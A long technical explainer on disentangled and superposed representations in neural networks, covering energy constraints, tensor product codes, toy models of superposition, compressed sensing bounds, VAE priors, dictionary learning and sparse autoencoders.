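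The best answer to such a question is a probability, which can be converted into a distance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 at each step. The average of 20 observations then has a standard error of about 0.045. If that average lies 0.05 beyond the line, the probability that the true point is also beyond it is about 87%. Conversely, an answer of 87% implies that the average lies 0.05 beyond the line. Distances from two lines that aren't parallel are enough to locate a point in the plane.

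Vafidis and colleagues prove a general version for D factors. A network that gives the correct probabilities must encode the best estimate of the factors if there are at least D questions and their boundaries point in enough different directions. If the output units have the usual S-shaped response, a linear readout can recover this estimate approximately. The theorem requires noise, because without it every correct answer is 0 or 1, which shows which side of a boundary the factors are on but not how far they are from it.

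They trained a linear readout on three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r², the share of variance predicted, was 0.96 across five recurrent networks, almost the same as the 0.97 for a readout trained on the whole plane. The readouts for the two factors were close to perpendicular when there were many questions. In transformers, this happened once there were as many questions as factors.

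But individual units in both kinds of network responded to both factors. Vafidis and colleagues conclude that disentanglement measures that require one factor per neuron may miss codes that generalise well.

The result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the networks found x and y in particular. The lines had random directions, so no pair of axes was special, and perpendicular readouts should also exist for x + y and x − y. Training preserved the geometry of the plane, which identifies the factors only up to a linear map. Questions that each depend on just a few factors could determine the axes, and Vafidis and colleagues cite such a theorem by Lachapelle and others. The recurrent networks also had 64 units for two factors, so they had plenty of dimensions.

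*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) had earlier reported that training on several tasks with shared layers seems to encourage disentanglement.

### What pulls a code onto its axes

A constraint can push a code to line up with its coordinates if it treats each coordinate separately, as a VAE's diagonal covariance does. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) study two other pressures, both inspired by neurons. Activity can't be negative, and it uses energy, which they measure as the sum of squared activities.

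Suppose we measure the ball's position from the centre of the picture, so that x and y each run from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries x must output x + 1 to stay non-negative. Its average energy is 4/3, with 1/3 from the variation in x and 1 from the added constant. A neuron for y uses the same average energy, so the total is 8/3.

In the rotated code, one neuron carries (x + y)/√2, which can be as low as −√2. Its constant must therefore be √2, which adds 2 to the energy. The neuron for (x − y)/√2 needs the same constant, so the total energy is 14/3. The rotated code uses more energy because x and y can reach their lowest values at the same time, which means a neuron that mixes them needs a larger constant.

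Whittington and colleagues prove that when a linear code for independent factors uses as little energy as possible, each neuron depends on at most one factor. They assume that the factors have equal variance and the same symmetric range. Several neurons may still depend on the same factor.

The published proof did not state that the code had to be linear, and a later correction shows that the theorem is false without this condition. The counterexample uses four neurons, which encode the positive and negative parts of (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Only one neuron in each pair is active at a time, so no constants are needed. This code uses half the energy of the best linear code with readout weights of the same total size. Splitting x and y themselves into positive and negative parts would use the same energy, so for codes of this form, minimizing energy doesn't favour either set of axes.

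The evidence for non-linear networks is therefore experimental. In the deep networks trained on non-linear data, only the later layers separated the factors. On Shapes3D, forcing the latent means to be non-negative improved β-VAE's disentanglement score.

Sparsity does not explain the effect. Whittington and colleagues found that penalizing the absolute size of the activity did not align the factors, and the ball example shows why. The average of |x| + |y| is 1 for the original coordinates and 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation, so the penalty is lower for the rotated code. If the factors were themselves sparse, the penalty would be lower for the aligned code.

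### Range matters more than independence

The energy argument depends on whether x and y can take their lowest values together, which is possible even if they are strongly correlated. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) turns this into an exact condition for linear codes. The condition compares the convex hull of the data, which is the outline a rubber band would make around the points, with an ellipse calculated from the factors' lowest values and correlations. In the code that uses the least energy, each neuron encodes a single factor if and only if the ellipse fits inside the hull.

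For the centred ball, the outline is a square and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, so the condition holds. Now suppose we remove the positions near the four corners, cutting the same amount from each. Separate neurons remain optimal until the cuts reach the circle. After that, mixing is better because x and y are never both close to their lowest values.

A rare combination of values can therefore matter more than a strong correlation. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' examples, removing a single data point changes the best code from separate to mixed. The best code is this sensitive partly because it must reconstruct the data perfectly. If some error is allowed, very improbable points don't affect it.

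The same pattern appeared in non-linear networks. In one task, the network saw a picture with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places it occupied within that region. Removing corner combinations caused much more mixing than introducing a similar amount of statistical dependence while keeping the corners. An autoencoder with quantised latents behaved similarly on rendered images, so missing combinations affect even a code with a built-in grid.

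Dorrell and colleagues use the condition to explain two conflicting results about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In one experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places for a whole day, and the grid patterns warped towards them. In the other, periods of fixed rewards alternated with periods of random ones, and the cells continued to code only for space. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. In simulations, neurons coded for position and reward separately until every room had fixed rewards.

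They also warn that a neuron may seem to respond to several factors when it codes for only one. They simulated an animal keeping track of three objects whose positions were correlated, with each neuron coding for one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see neurons for the third that seemed to respond to both known objects.

The recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues had mixed units, even though their factors filled a square and their activity was non-negative. This need not contradict the theory, because the loss they describe has no energy cost, and Whittington and colleagues found that leaving out any one of their own constraints produced mixed codes.

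Neither energy theorem guarantees full disentangling when there are fewer neurons than factors. Whittington and colleagues state that a layer needs at least as many neurons as factors to disentangle them all, and the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues assumes more neurons than factors.

### Codes that add everything together

Some codes are designed to spread every factor over all the coordinates. Paul Smolensky's 1990 tensor product representation describes a scene as a set of roles and fillers. A role is a type of factor, such as colour, and a filler is its value, such as purple. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other. The code for the scene is the sum of the bound pairs.

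Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, give a small example for a purple square. The roles are colour = (1, 2) and shape = (1, 1), and the fillers are purple = (1, 1) and square = (2, 3). Binding purple to colour gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and binding square to shape gives (2, 3, 2, 3). The sum is (3, 4, 4, 5). (The paper prints it as (3, 4, 3, 4), which is a slip.)

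Every number in this code depends on both factors, but the factors are easy to recover from its two halves, (3, 4) and (4, 5). Subtracting the first half from the second gives (1, 1), which represents purple. Doubling the first half and then subtracting the second gives (2, 3), which represents square.

This exact recovery works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. Each factor then has its own subspace, so the code meets the symmetry-based definition even when it is not axis-aligned. If the role vectors lie along the axes, the sum reduces to the fillers in separate slots.

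Papers on tensor products often describe the pairs as "superposed", meaning only that they are added together. Independent roles can't outnumber the dimensions of the role vectors, so there are always enough dimensions for all the factors.

Sun and colleagues developed Soft TPR, in which the encoder's output only has to be close to an exact tensor product. It learns from pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, plus a label identifying that factor. On DCI, a standard disentanglement score, it reached 0.83 on MPI3D and 0.86 on Cars3D, while the best competing scores were 0.48 and 0.66. On Shapes3D, a version of the pair-based method of Locatello, Poole and colleagues scored higher, with 0.96 against 0.93. Sun and colleagues calculated Soft TPR's scores after converting each output to an exact tensor product, so the scores don't describe the raw output.

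Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in the 1990s, keep the code from growing. They bind a role to a filler by circular convolution, which combines two vectors of m numbers into another vector of m numbers. A tensor product of the same two vectors would have m² numbers. But unbinding a role returns its filler plus noise from all the other pairs.

Suppose the vectors are chosen at random, with 1,000 dimensions and length 1, and the roles preserve length. If the code is a sum of ten role-filler pairs, unbinding one role gives the right filler plus nine unrelated vectors of the same length. The result's dot product with the right filler is about 1, while its dot product with a wrong filler is typically within about 0.1 of zero. A decoder can therefore pick the right filler from a list, but this selection is non-linear.

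Holographic codes can also exceed the limit on dimensions. Ten roles with 200 possible fillers each give 2,000 role-filler pairs, which can't all have independent directions in 1,000 dimensions. A code like this does not meet the symmetry-based definition for vector codes, although its factors can usually be recovered.

| Code | Does each coordinate serve only one factor? | Does each factor have its own independent subspace? |
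|---|---|---|
| Ball as (x, y) | yes | yes |
| Hue as (cos θ, sin θ), next to a coordinate for size | yes | yes |
| Ball as (x + y, x − y) | no | yes |
| Tensor product with the roles above | no | yes |
| Ball and lamp as (x + 2s, y + 2s) | no | no |
| Holographic code with 2,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions | no | no |

### Are the axes worth having?

The main advantage of an aligned code is that people can use it without first finding the feature directions. They can vary one coordinate at a time and see what changes in the picture. In the rotated code, moving the ball right by 0.1 means adding 0.1 to both numbers. This is just as easy once we know the direction, but finding it requires labels or further assumptions about the data.

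Aligned codes also make it easier to count factors, at least when each factor needs only one number. If we know only that a code fills two dimensions, the code could represent the ball's two position coordinates or a single hue.

Sun and colleagues argue against giving each factor its own slot. They suggest that separate slots restrict the flow of gradients during training, limit how much each factor can express, and leave each factor vulnerable to noise in its few coordinates.

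The argument about expressiveness is weak because a tensor product with independent roles is an invertible linear mixture of the slots, so each factor has exactly as many dimensions as before. Spreading the factors out protects them if a single coordinate fails, but it doesn't help against equal noise in every coordinate and can even amplify its effect. For example, the roles (1, 2) and (1, 1) point in similar directions, so the recovered fillers are about 3.2 times as noisy as with perpendicular roles of the same lengths.

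Some evidence supports the argument about training, but not strongly. When Sun and colleagues made the code less distributed, its DCI score on MPI3D fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The spread between runs of the less distributed version was 0.14, about as large as the drop.

Some factors, such as hue, don't fit on a single coordinate, which is a better reason not to insist on one coordinate per factor. Under Whittington and colleagues' measure of disentanglement, each neuron should respond to only one factor, but a factor can use any number of neurons. The hue pair meets this criterion, but the ball's rotated code doesn't because its neurons respond to more than one factor.

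## What happens when there are more factors than dimensions?

Some factors, such as hue, take up more than one dimension, so a code with as many dimensions as factors can still have too few. The result depends mainly on how many factors vary at once.

### Dense factors

Suppose every factor varies from picture to picture, as the ball's x and y do, and the encoder has a single number for both. The ball can move between two positions with different codes along two routes that meet only at their ends. If the code changes continuously, it passes through every value between those two codes on both routes, so some position on one route must have the same code as a position on the other.

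The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Karol Borsuk published in 1933, extends this to any number of dimensions. Every continuous map from a sphere in n-dimensional space to a space with fewer than n dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. If the possible values of n factors fill a region of n-dimensional space, that region contains a sphere, so any continuous encoder with fewer than n latents must map two different combinations of factor values to the same latent values.

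Pictures with the same code need not look alike. With the dimmable lamp, the scene has three factors (x, y, b) that fill a cube, and the cube contains a sphere of radius 0.5. Any continuous code of two numbers therefore gives the same values to two scenes a distance of 1 apart, so every decoder is off by at least 0.5 on one of them. For example, the code (x + b, y + b) maps both (0.79, 0.79, 0.21) and (0.21, 0.21, 0.79) to (1, 1).

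The encoder can drop a factor or mix several together. It can also fold the code back on itself, so that only certain distant factor settings share the same code. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, lists the same three outcomes for VAEs with too few latents.

A discontinuous code can get around the theorem. Elhage and colleagues give an example that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one number. With ten steps, the formula is t = (⌊10x⌋ + y)/10, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The pair (0.37, 0.82) becomes 0.382, from which a decoder can recover that x is between 0.3 and 0.4 and that y is 0.82. Networks compute continuous functions, but they can approximate each jump with a steep slope. Even a rough version with three steps had a lower error than keeping only one of the numbers or storing their average. Elhage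 and colleagues still doubt that trained networks use such codes widely.

### Six directions in a plane

The theorem doesn't apply to sparse factors, because their possible values don't fill a region. If at most one of n factors is non-zero at a time, the possible settings form n lines that cross at the origin. These lines can all fit in a plane, however large n is.

Suppose six factors, each positive or negative, are represented in a plane by unit vectors at 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and only one factor is active at a time. The code (1, 1.73) lies on the 60-degree line at a distance of 2 from the origin, so the third factor has the value 2. The code (−1, −1.73) gives it the value −2. A decoder can tell which factor is active and how strongly, whereas an axis-aligned code in a plane can represent only two factors.

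This stops working when two factors can be active at once. The directions at 0 and 120 degrees add up to (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), which is the direction at 60 degrees. Any two of the six directions can combine to reach any point in the plane, so the code (0.5, 0.87) has eleven possible explanations, which are the third factor alone and each of the ten pairs that leave it out.

If two different settings with at most k active factors each have the same linear code, their difference has at most 2k non-zero factors and a code of zero. To prevent this, every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions. This minimum doesn't depend on the total number of factors. When k = 2, for example, four dimensions are enough, in principle, to distinguish every pair drawn from a million factors.

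In practice, the number of factors matters because codes are noisy and each added factor brings the lines closer together. With two perpendicular lines, a factor of value 1 can be misread if noise shifts its code by 0.71. With six lines, a shift of 0.26 is enough.

### The toy-model experiments

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such codes. Their network compresses n features into m numbers and then rebuilds them:

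**h** = W**f**, **f̂** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, **b** is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network receives the true features as its input, so the experiment shows how a network stores features but not whether it could find them in pictures.

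With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found three different codes:

| Sparsity | Features stored | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | the two most important | perpendicular directions |
| 80% | the four most important | two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | all five | a pentagon |

A pair of opposite directions is the code f₁ − f₂ again, and the ReLU decodes it by setting the inactive feature's negative estimate to zero. In the pentagon, an active feature with value a adds 0.31a to the estimate of each of its two neighbours, which the ReLU can't remove. A negative bias can cancel small errors like these, but it also shrinks the true values. Without the final ReLU, the network stores only the two most important features, however sparse the features are.

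All of this depends on features rarely being active together. At 90% sparsity, about 80% of the examples with any active feature have exactly one, compared with 61% at 80% sparsity.

The changes between codes are abrupt, as we can see with two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, the first has importance 1, and the second has a lower importance I. Ignoring biases, dropping the second feature causes an average loss of Ip/3. Storing both as f₁ − f₂ causes an error only when both are active. Each estimate is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, for an average loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing the dimension is better when

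p < 2I/(1 + I)

For I = 0.1, this means p is below about 0.18. At the threshold, the second feature's weight in the better of these two codes jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues also saw sharp transitions in trained networks, which they call phase changes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind adds that when both features are common and important, the best network stores their sum instead.

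Correlations between features affect how the network arranges them. If two features always occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores their sum. It tends to assign opposite directions to features that never occur together.

### Computing with superposed features

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. When they were sparse enough, the network used neurons for more than one feature and handled more features than it had neurons.

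One shared neuron computes roughly ReLU(2f₁ − ½f₂), then adds about half its output to the estimate of |f₁| and about twice its output to the estimate of |f₂|. If only f₂ is active, at −1, the neuron correctly adds 1 to the second estimate and only 0.25 to the first. If only f₁ is active, at 1, it correctly adds 1 to the first but wrongly adds 4 to the second. Another neuron then subtracts a large amount from the second estimate, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

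The hidden neurons in this network form a privileged basis. The dense features lined up with these neurons, but the sparse features were still superposed.

An L1 penalty can prevent superposition. It adds λ Σⱼ |hⱼ| to the loss, which penalizes the total size of the hidden activations. Elhage and colleagues report that it easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss, roughly because the network stops representing features below some level of importance. The KL term of a β-VAE sets a similar threshold. Elhage and colleagues expect the L1 penalty to raise the loss by a large amount in real language models, which seem to have many very sparse features.

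In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much superposition can help in a similar network. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, t^r, and made all features equally important. Compared with always outputting zero, the network can reduce the loss by order pm without superposition. For very sparse features, superposition raises the reduction to order pm^r. With a cubic activation, ten dimensions and p = 0.001, this is about 100 times as large, ignoring constant factors. For less sparse features, their upper and lower bounds differ, so the size of the benefit is still unknown.

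### How much overlap is unavoidable

If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, and n is greater than m, their squared overlaps have a minimum total:

Σ (**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different directions. The six directions in the plane have a total of 12, exactly the minimum. Shi and colleagues also give the Welch bound, which says that at least one pair must overlap by √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more. For 300 factors in a bottleneck of ten latents, that is 0.31.

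Overlap harms linear decoders most. If n uncorrelated features with equal variance are stored in m dimensions, the best linear decoder loses at least as much as if it had dropped n − m features and kept the rest perfectly, so superposition has no benefit in that case. This doesn't hold for correlated features, because an active feature is then evidence for others. Prieto and colleagues accordingly distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder recovers a feature accurately enough, from non-linear superposition, where only another kind of decoder can.

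Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |**w**ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)²

Here j runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has ½, each feature in a pentagon has ⅖, and each of the six directions in the plane has ⅓. These shares can't add up to more than m, so storing more features makes the average share smaller.

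In networks that compressed 400 features into 30 dimensions, each feature's share of a dimension clustered at particular fractions, such as ½ for features arranged in pairs and ¾ for those in tetrahedra. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains this by proving that when such a network uses all its capacity, its features split into groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace. These subspaces are mutually perpendicular, so features in different groups don't interfere.

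### How many active factors a decoder can handle

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives the standard estimate of the width a code needs. To recover every k-sparse setting of n factors reliably, m must be of order

k log(n/k)

This bound is higher than the 2k dimensions needed without noise, and it depends on n only through a logarithm. Elhage and colleagues show that the same limit applies to their network. If the network recovered every k-sparse input accurately, we could turn it into a compressed-sensing algorithm by keeping its k largest outputs and adjusting them to fit the code. The proof assumes that W nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

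The formula allows exponentially many factors only if k stays fixed as n grows. If each factor is active with a fixed probability p, then k is about pn, and the number of factors per dimension is at most of order 1/(p ln(1/p)). Up to a constant multiple, this bound is about 4 for p = 0.1, 22 for p = 0.01 and 145 for p = 0.001.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that a linear decoder needs more dimensions, nearly k² of them, if the same decoder must work for all k-sparse inputs. The reason is easiest to see with random directions, which typically overlap by about 1/√m in m dimensions. In the worst case, the interference from k active factors all has the same sign and adds up to k/√m. Keeping that below a fixed tolerance requires m to grow like k². The proof covers all linear decoders, including those whose readout directions differ from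 the feature directions. Adding a bias and an activation function to the decoder barely reduces the required width.

The worst case is uncommon, though. Interference from different factors usually has mixed signs and partly cancels, for a total of about √(k/m), so a width proportional to k is usually enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise for random directions and any one fixed set of active factors. In the noiseless case, it is enough to have

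m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

where ε is the allowed error and δ the probability of failure. For a million factors with ten active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,530 dimensions.

The table compares the growth rates for the same million factors, ten of which are active. The last column ignores constant multipliers, so its numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Decoder | Which inputs | Order of the width | n = 1,000,000, k = 10 |
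|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, using sparsity | all k-sparse inputs | k log(n/k) | 115 |
| Linear (Vompa) | most, with random directions | k log n | 138 |
| Linear (Garg and colleagues) | all k-sparse inputs | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | 500 to 1,380 |

### What would a VAE do?

A VAE has a non-linear decoder, so in principle it could use the more compact codes. But its encoder adds noise to every latent, and its loss includes the KL term.

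The KL term penalizes information in the code, whether or not factors share latents. Suppose a factor appears in a picture with probability p, independently of everything else. Recording it perfectly takes H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) nats per picture, and the average KL term can't be smaller than the information in the code. Dividing H(p) by p gives about 5.6 nats per appearance for p = 0.01 and 7.9 nats for p = 0.001. Recording the factor therefore lowers a β-VAE's loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than β times that amount per appearance.

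A factor that is ten times as rare takes only about 2.3 more nats to encode each time it appears, so rarity alone is a weak reason for a VAE to drop it.

Because of the noise, crowded codes need a larger KL term to reach the same accuracy. To misread factors as rarely as a code with two perpendicular directions, the six-direction code needs noise 2.7 times smaller. Reducing the noise that much adds about 1 nat per latent to the KL term whenever a factor is active. The encoder could instead move the active codes further from the origin, but that also increases the KL term.

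The diagonal covariance adds a smaller penalty. Small noise across a line doesn't affect a decoder that chooses the nearest of the six lines, but noise along the line changes the factor's apparent strength. The best noise is therefore narrow along the line and wide across it. The encoder can produce this shape only for the two lines that lie on the axes. If the ideal precision is 50 along the line and 2 across it, each of the other four factors loses about 0.84 nats when active. This loss might affect which factors are placed on the axes, but it seems too small to stop the others from being stored.

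Putting extra weight on the total correlation, as FactorVAE does, more strongly discourages encoding all six factors in two latents. When one of the four off-axis factors is active, both latents move away from zero together. This makes the latents clearly dependent, even though they are uncorrelated overall, so the penalty is lower for a code that keeps two factors on the axes and drops the other four.

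Kalinin considers a related case where each picture shows exactly one of several states. After ideal training, each latent has mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, and the KL term is lower when the noise around each state's code is wider. The VAE therefore has to fit the noise around every code into a limited space without too much overlap. A rare state may stay unresolved, form a small island or end up in the boundary between two common states, depending on how frequent it is and how similar it is to the common states.

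Kalinin also shows a VAE with two latents that maps different handwritten digits to different regions of the plane. This is not quite superposition, because digits can have separate regions without having separate directions, and the code for two digits at once need not be the sum of their codes.

### Does a Gaussian prior force superposition?

In the footnote mentioned earlier, Elhage and colleagues suggest that Gaussian latent spaces "may in fact force models to use superposition". A sum of sparse factors does look more Gaussian than the individual factors. The lamp's excess kurtosis is about 95, and a latent that adds N independent lamps like it with equal weights has an excess kurtosis of 95/N, which is below 1 for 100 lamps.

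But an encoder can fit a single sparse factor to a Gaussian prior without mixing it with others. For example, it can reserve one latent for the lamp, leaving it at the prior when the lamp is off and outputting mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.3 when it is on. The KL divergence then averages only 0.07 nats per picture, and the mismatch with the prior is just part of that. The best decoder gets the lamp wrong in about 0.2% of pictures. A GAN's generator can represent the lamp even more easily, by turning it on whenever one particular Gaussian input exceeds 2.33.

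The argument also doesn't distinguish superposition from rotation. Suppose 100 latents each encode one lamp. A rotation could spread every lamp equally over all the latents, reducing each latent's excess kurtosis to about 1 without any superposition. This doesn't help a VAE, because rotating the whole code doesn't bring it closer to the prior.

The same distinction weakens the case for superposition. If k factors are active at a time and each affects all the latents about equally, a single latent's excess kurtosis is roughly 1/k, so with ten active factors each latent looks nearly Gaussian on its own. But apart from the encoder's noise, the codes still lie on ten-dimensional slices of the latent space, so their joint distribution is far from an isotropic Gaussian. A Gaussian prior may somewhat reduce the penalty for superposition, but "force" is too strong a word. A shortage of latents explains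 superposition much better.

Trained models don't always match the Gaussian prior. Kalinin points out that separate clusters can together have mean 0 and variance 1. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) reports signs that the codes of real images are far from the Gaussian prior. *Flexible Prior Distributions for Deep Generative Models* (2017) describes an experiment that mapped 1,024 handwritten digits back into the 20-dimensional input space of a GAN. The distances between clusters rose from 0.1 times those within clusters before training to 1.9 times after. The inputs used to generate new pictures are still drawn from a Gaussian, so this result concerns only the codes of real pictures.

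No one seems to have directly tested for superposition in the latents of VAEs, GANs or diffusion models (which generate images by gradually removing noise). *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to text-to-image diffusion models, but it assumes superposition. VAEs trained on handwritten digits leave some latents unused, as *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also reports. This is weak indirect evidence that they have enough dimensions, at least for such simple images.

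The closest experiment is probably in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024), which used ordinary autoencoders and simulated data with known variables. Sparse autoencoders almost perfectly recovered the observed variables and the hidden variables directly behind them. But no single learned feature represented any of the original random variables, and sparse autoencoders recovered the variables no better than PCA or ICA.

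Schuster also trained a sparse autoencoder on the 20-dimensional representations of a model of single cells. It ended up with 5,318 working features, with about 186 active per cell. The number of features can't be the number of superposed factors, because twenty dimensions can't uniquely determine the values of more than ten active factors in a linear code, even without noise. Schuster also deliberately chose an autoencoder large enough to produce some redundant features.

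A more direct test would be to train VAEs on images with a known number of sparse factors, varying the number of latents from well below that number to well above it. If the VAEs used superposition, a decoder should be able to recover more factors than there are latents, and the number recovered should fall as more factors are active at once.

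## Can individual factors be recovered once they share dimensions?

A network that packs many factors into few dimensions usually learns a decoder at the same time. Someone who studies only the learned representation doesn't have that decoder, so they must work out both the feature directions and the factors' values. Sometimes they can recover the directions from the data but not the values.

### When the directions are known

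Suppose the code is **h** = W**z**, where the columns of W are the n feature directions and at most k of the factors in **z** are non-zero. The requirement from the previous section, that every set of 2k directions be linearly independent, is called the spark condition. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, so the condition is that the spark of W exceeds 2k. The six directions in a plane have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but no three are. They meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

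The spark condition guarantees that only one k-sparse answer exists, but it doesn't provide a quick way to find it. Trying every set of active factors takes far too long when n is large. Compressed sensing usually looks instead for the **z** that reproduces the code with the smallest total |z₁| + … + |zₙ|, which a computer can find efficiently. The Lasso is a version that allows a small error in reproducing the code to make the total smaller.

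For example, if three unit directions lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the 60-degree factor with value 1 has the same code as the other two factors together, each with value 1. The totals are 1 and 2, so the method correctly picks the single factor. When one factor is active, the method always succeeds if the directions have equal length and no two are parallel, because producing the same code from other directions requires a larger total. With several active factors, the spark condition no longer guarantees that the method works. Compressed sensing then relies on stronger conditions, such as requiring W to nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector.

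### When the directions are unknown

ICA can find the directions even when there are more sources than measurements. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) starts from the known result that, if no source is Gaussian, the data determine the directions if and only if no two are parallel. The ball with the dimmable lamp meets both conditions, since its position and brightness are uniform and independent, and the directions in the code (x + b, y + b) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Enough pictures would therefore reveal all three directions, up to order and scale. But the position and brightness in any one picture would stay ambiguous, because two equations can't fix three unknowns, even with known coefficients.

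A single Gaussian source can also make the directions ambiguous. Wang and Seigal give an example with these same three directions, in which two different sets of independent sources produce identical data. The Gaussian source has direction (1, 1) in one set and (1, 2) in the other. For typical directions, this problem doesn't arise with at most m(m − 1)/2 sources for m measurements, or 45 for ten. A particular algorithm may have its own limit. The method in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) allows at most m(m + 1)/2 sources, or 55 for ten measurements.

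Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study equally spaced directions in a plane, like the six directions but with every source active all the time. They assume the number of sources, their distribution and the spacing are known, leaving only the angle of the whole arrangement to estimate. With ten sources, the directions are 18 degrees apart, and finding the angle to within 4.5 degrees at least 75% of the time takes at least about 60 million observations. This number grows exponentially with the number of sources. Even spacing causes the difficulty because it removes the differences in low-order statistics that would reveal the angle. Excess kurtosis, for instance, is 0.6 in every direction.

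Sparse factors are far easier to recover. If only one factor is active at a time, every observation lies on that factor's line, and a scatter plot of a few dozen points would show all the lines.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field made sparsity the basis of a learning method in 1996. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, looks for a list of directions (the dictionary, D) and a sparse code **a** for each example, by minimising

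|**h** − D**a**|² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

Training alternates between finding the codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes. On small patches of natural photographs, this method learned short striped patterns, each with its own position and angle, similar to those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. The dictionary can have more directions than a patch has pixels.

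Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the spark condition, which makes recovery possible with known directions, is also enough when the directions are unknown, provided the data are varied enough. Any k-sparse coding that reproduces the data exactly must then match the true one, up to order and scale.

The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose the data include each of the n factors on its own. Another dictionary that uses one direction per example must contain a direction parallel to each factor's code. The spark condition rules out parallel codes, so this dictionary needs n different directions. If it has only n entries, they must all match the true ones.

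For larger k, the theorem requires many more examples. One version requires k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k active factors, which is 360 examples for 16 factors and k = 2, but about 3 × 10⁵⁴ for a million factors and k = 10. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, so practical methods may need far fewer. The theorem also compares only dictionaries of equal size, and in practice nobody knows the right size.

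The codes can still be recovered after the data is reduced to fewer dimensions. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that replaced each 256-pixel image patch with 128 random weighted sums of its pixels. The dictionary learned from these sums looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches revealed the familiar striped patterns.

### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning solves a new optimisation problem for every example, which is slow for the billions of activations a language model can supply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that step with a one-layer encoder:

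**a** = σ(E(**h** − **b**) + **c**), **ĥ** = D**a** + **b**

Here **h** is the activity of the layer under study, with m numbers, and **a** has M numbers, where M is usually several times m or more. E and D are matrices, and **b** and **c** are lists of constants. The function σ makes most of **a** zero. It may be a ReLU, with the penalty λ Σⱼ aⱼ added to the squared error |**h** − **ĥ**|², or TopK, which keeps only the k largest entries. The penalty also shrinks the active entries below their proper values. Researchers normally fix the columns of D at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. Many also add a loss that revives entries that never activate.

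Training the SAE produces M directions, the columns of D, and, for each example, a sparse list of how strongly each direction is active. Ideally, this restores one feature per axis, but the axes belong to a wider space that the researcher built afterwards. The original layer still has m dimensions, and the next layer takes its input from those. M must be at least the number of factors, so the SAE replaces the limit set by the layer's width with one set by M.

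*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE, without constants or a penalty, recovers the true features when they are extremely sparse, but not in general. It gives two small examples in which recovery fails for different reasons.

In one example, three features are stored in two dimensions, the last two in opposite directions. The true values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produce the code (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). Both sets of values produce the same code, so no decoder could tell them apart, and the error is not due to the encoder.

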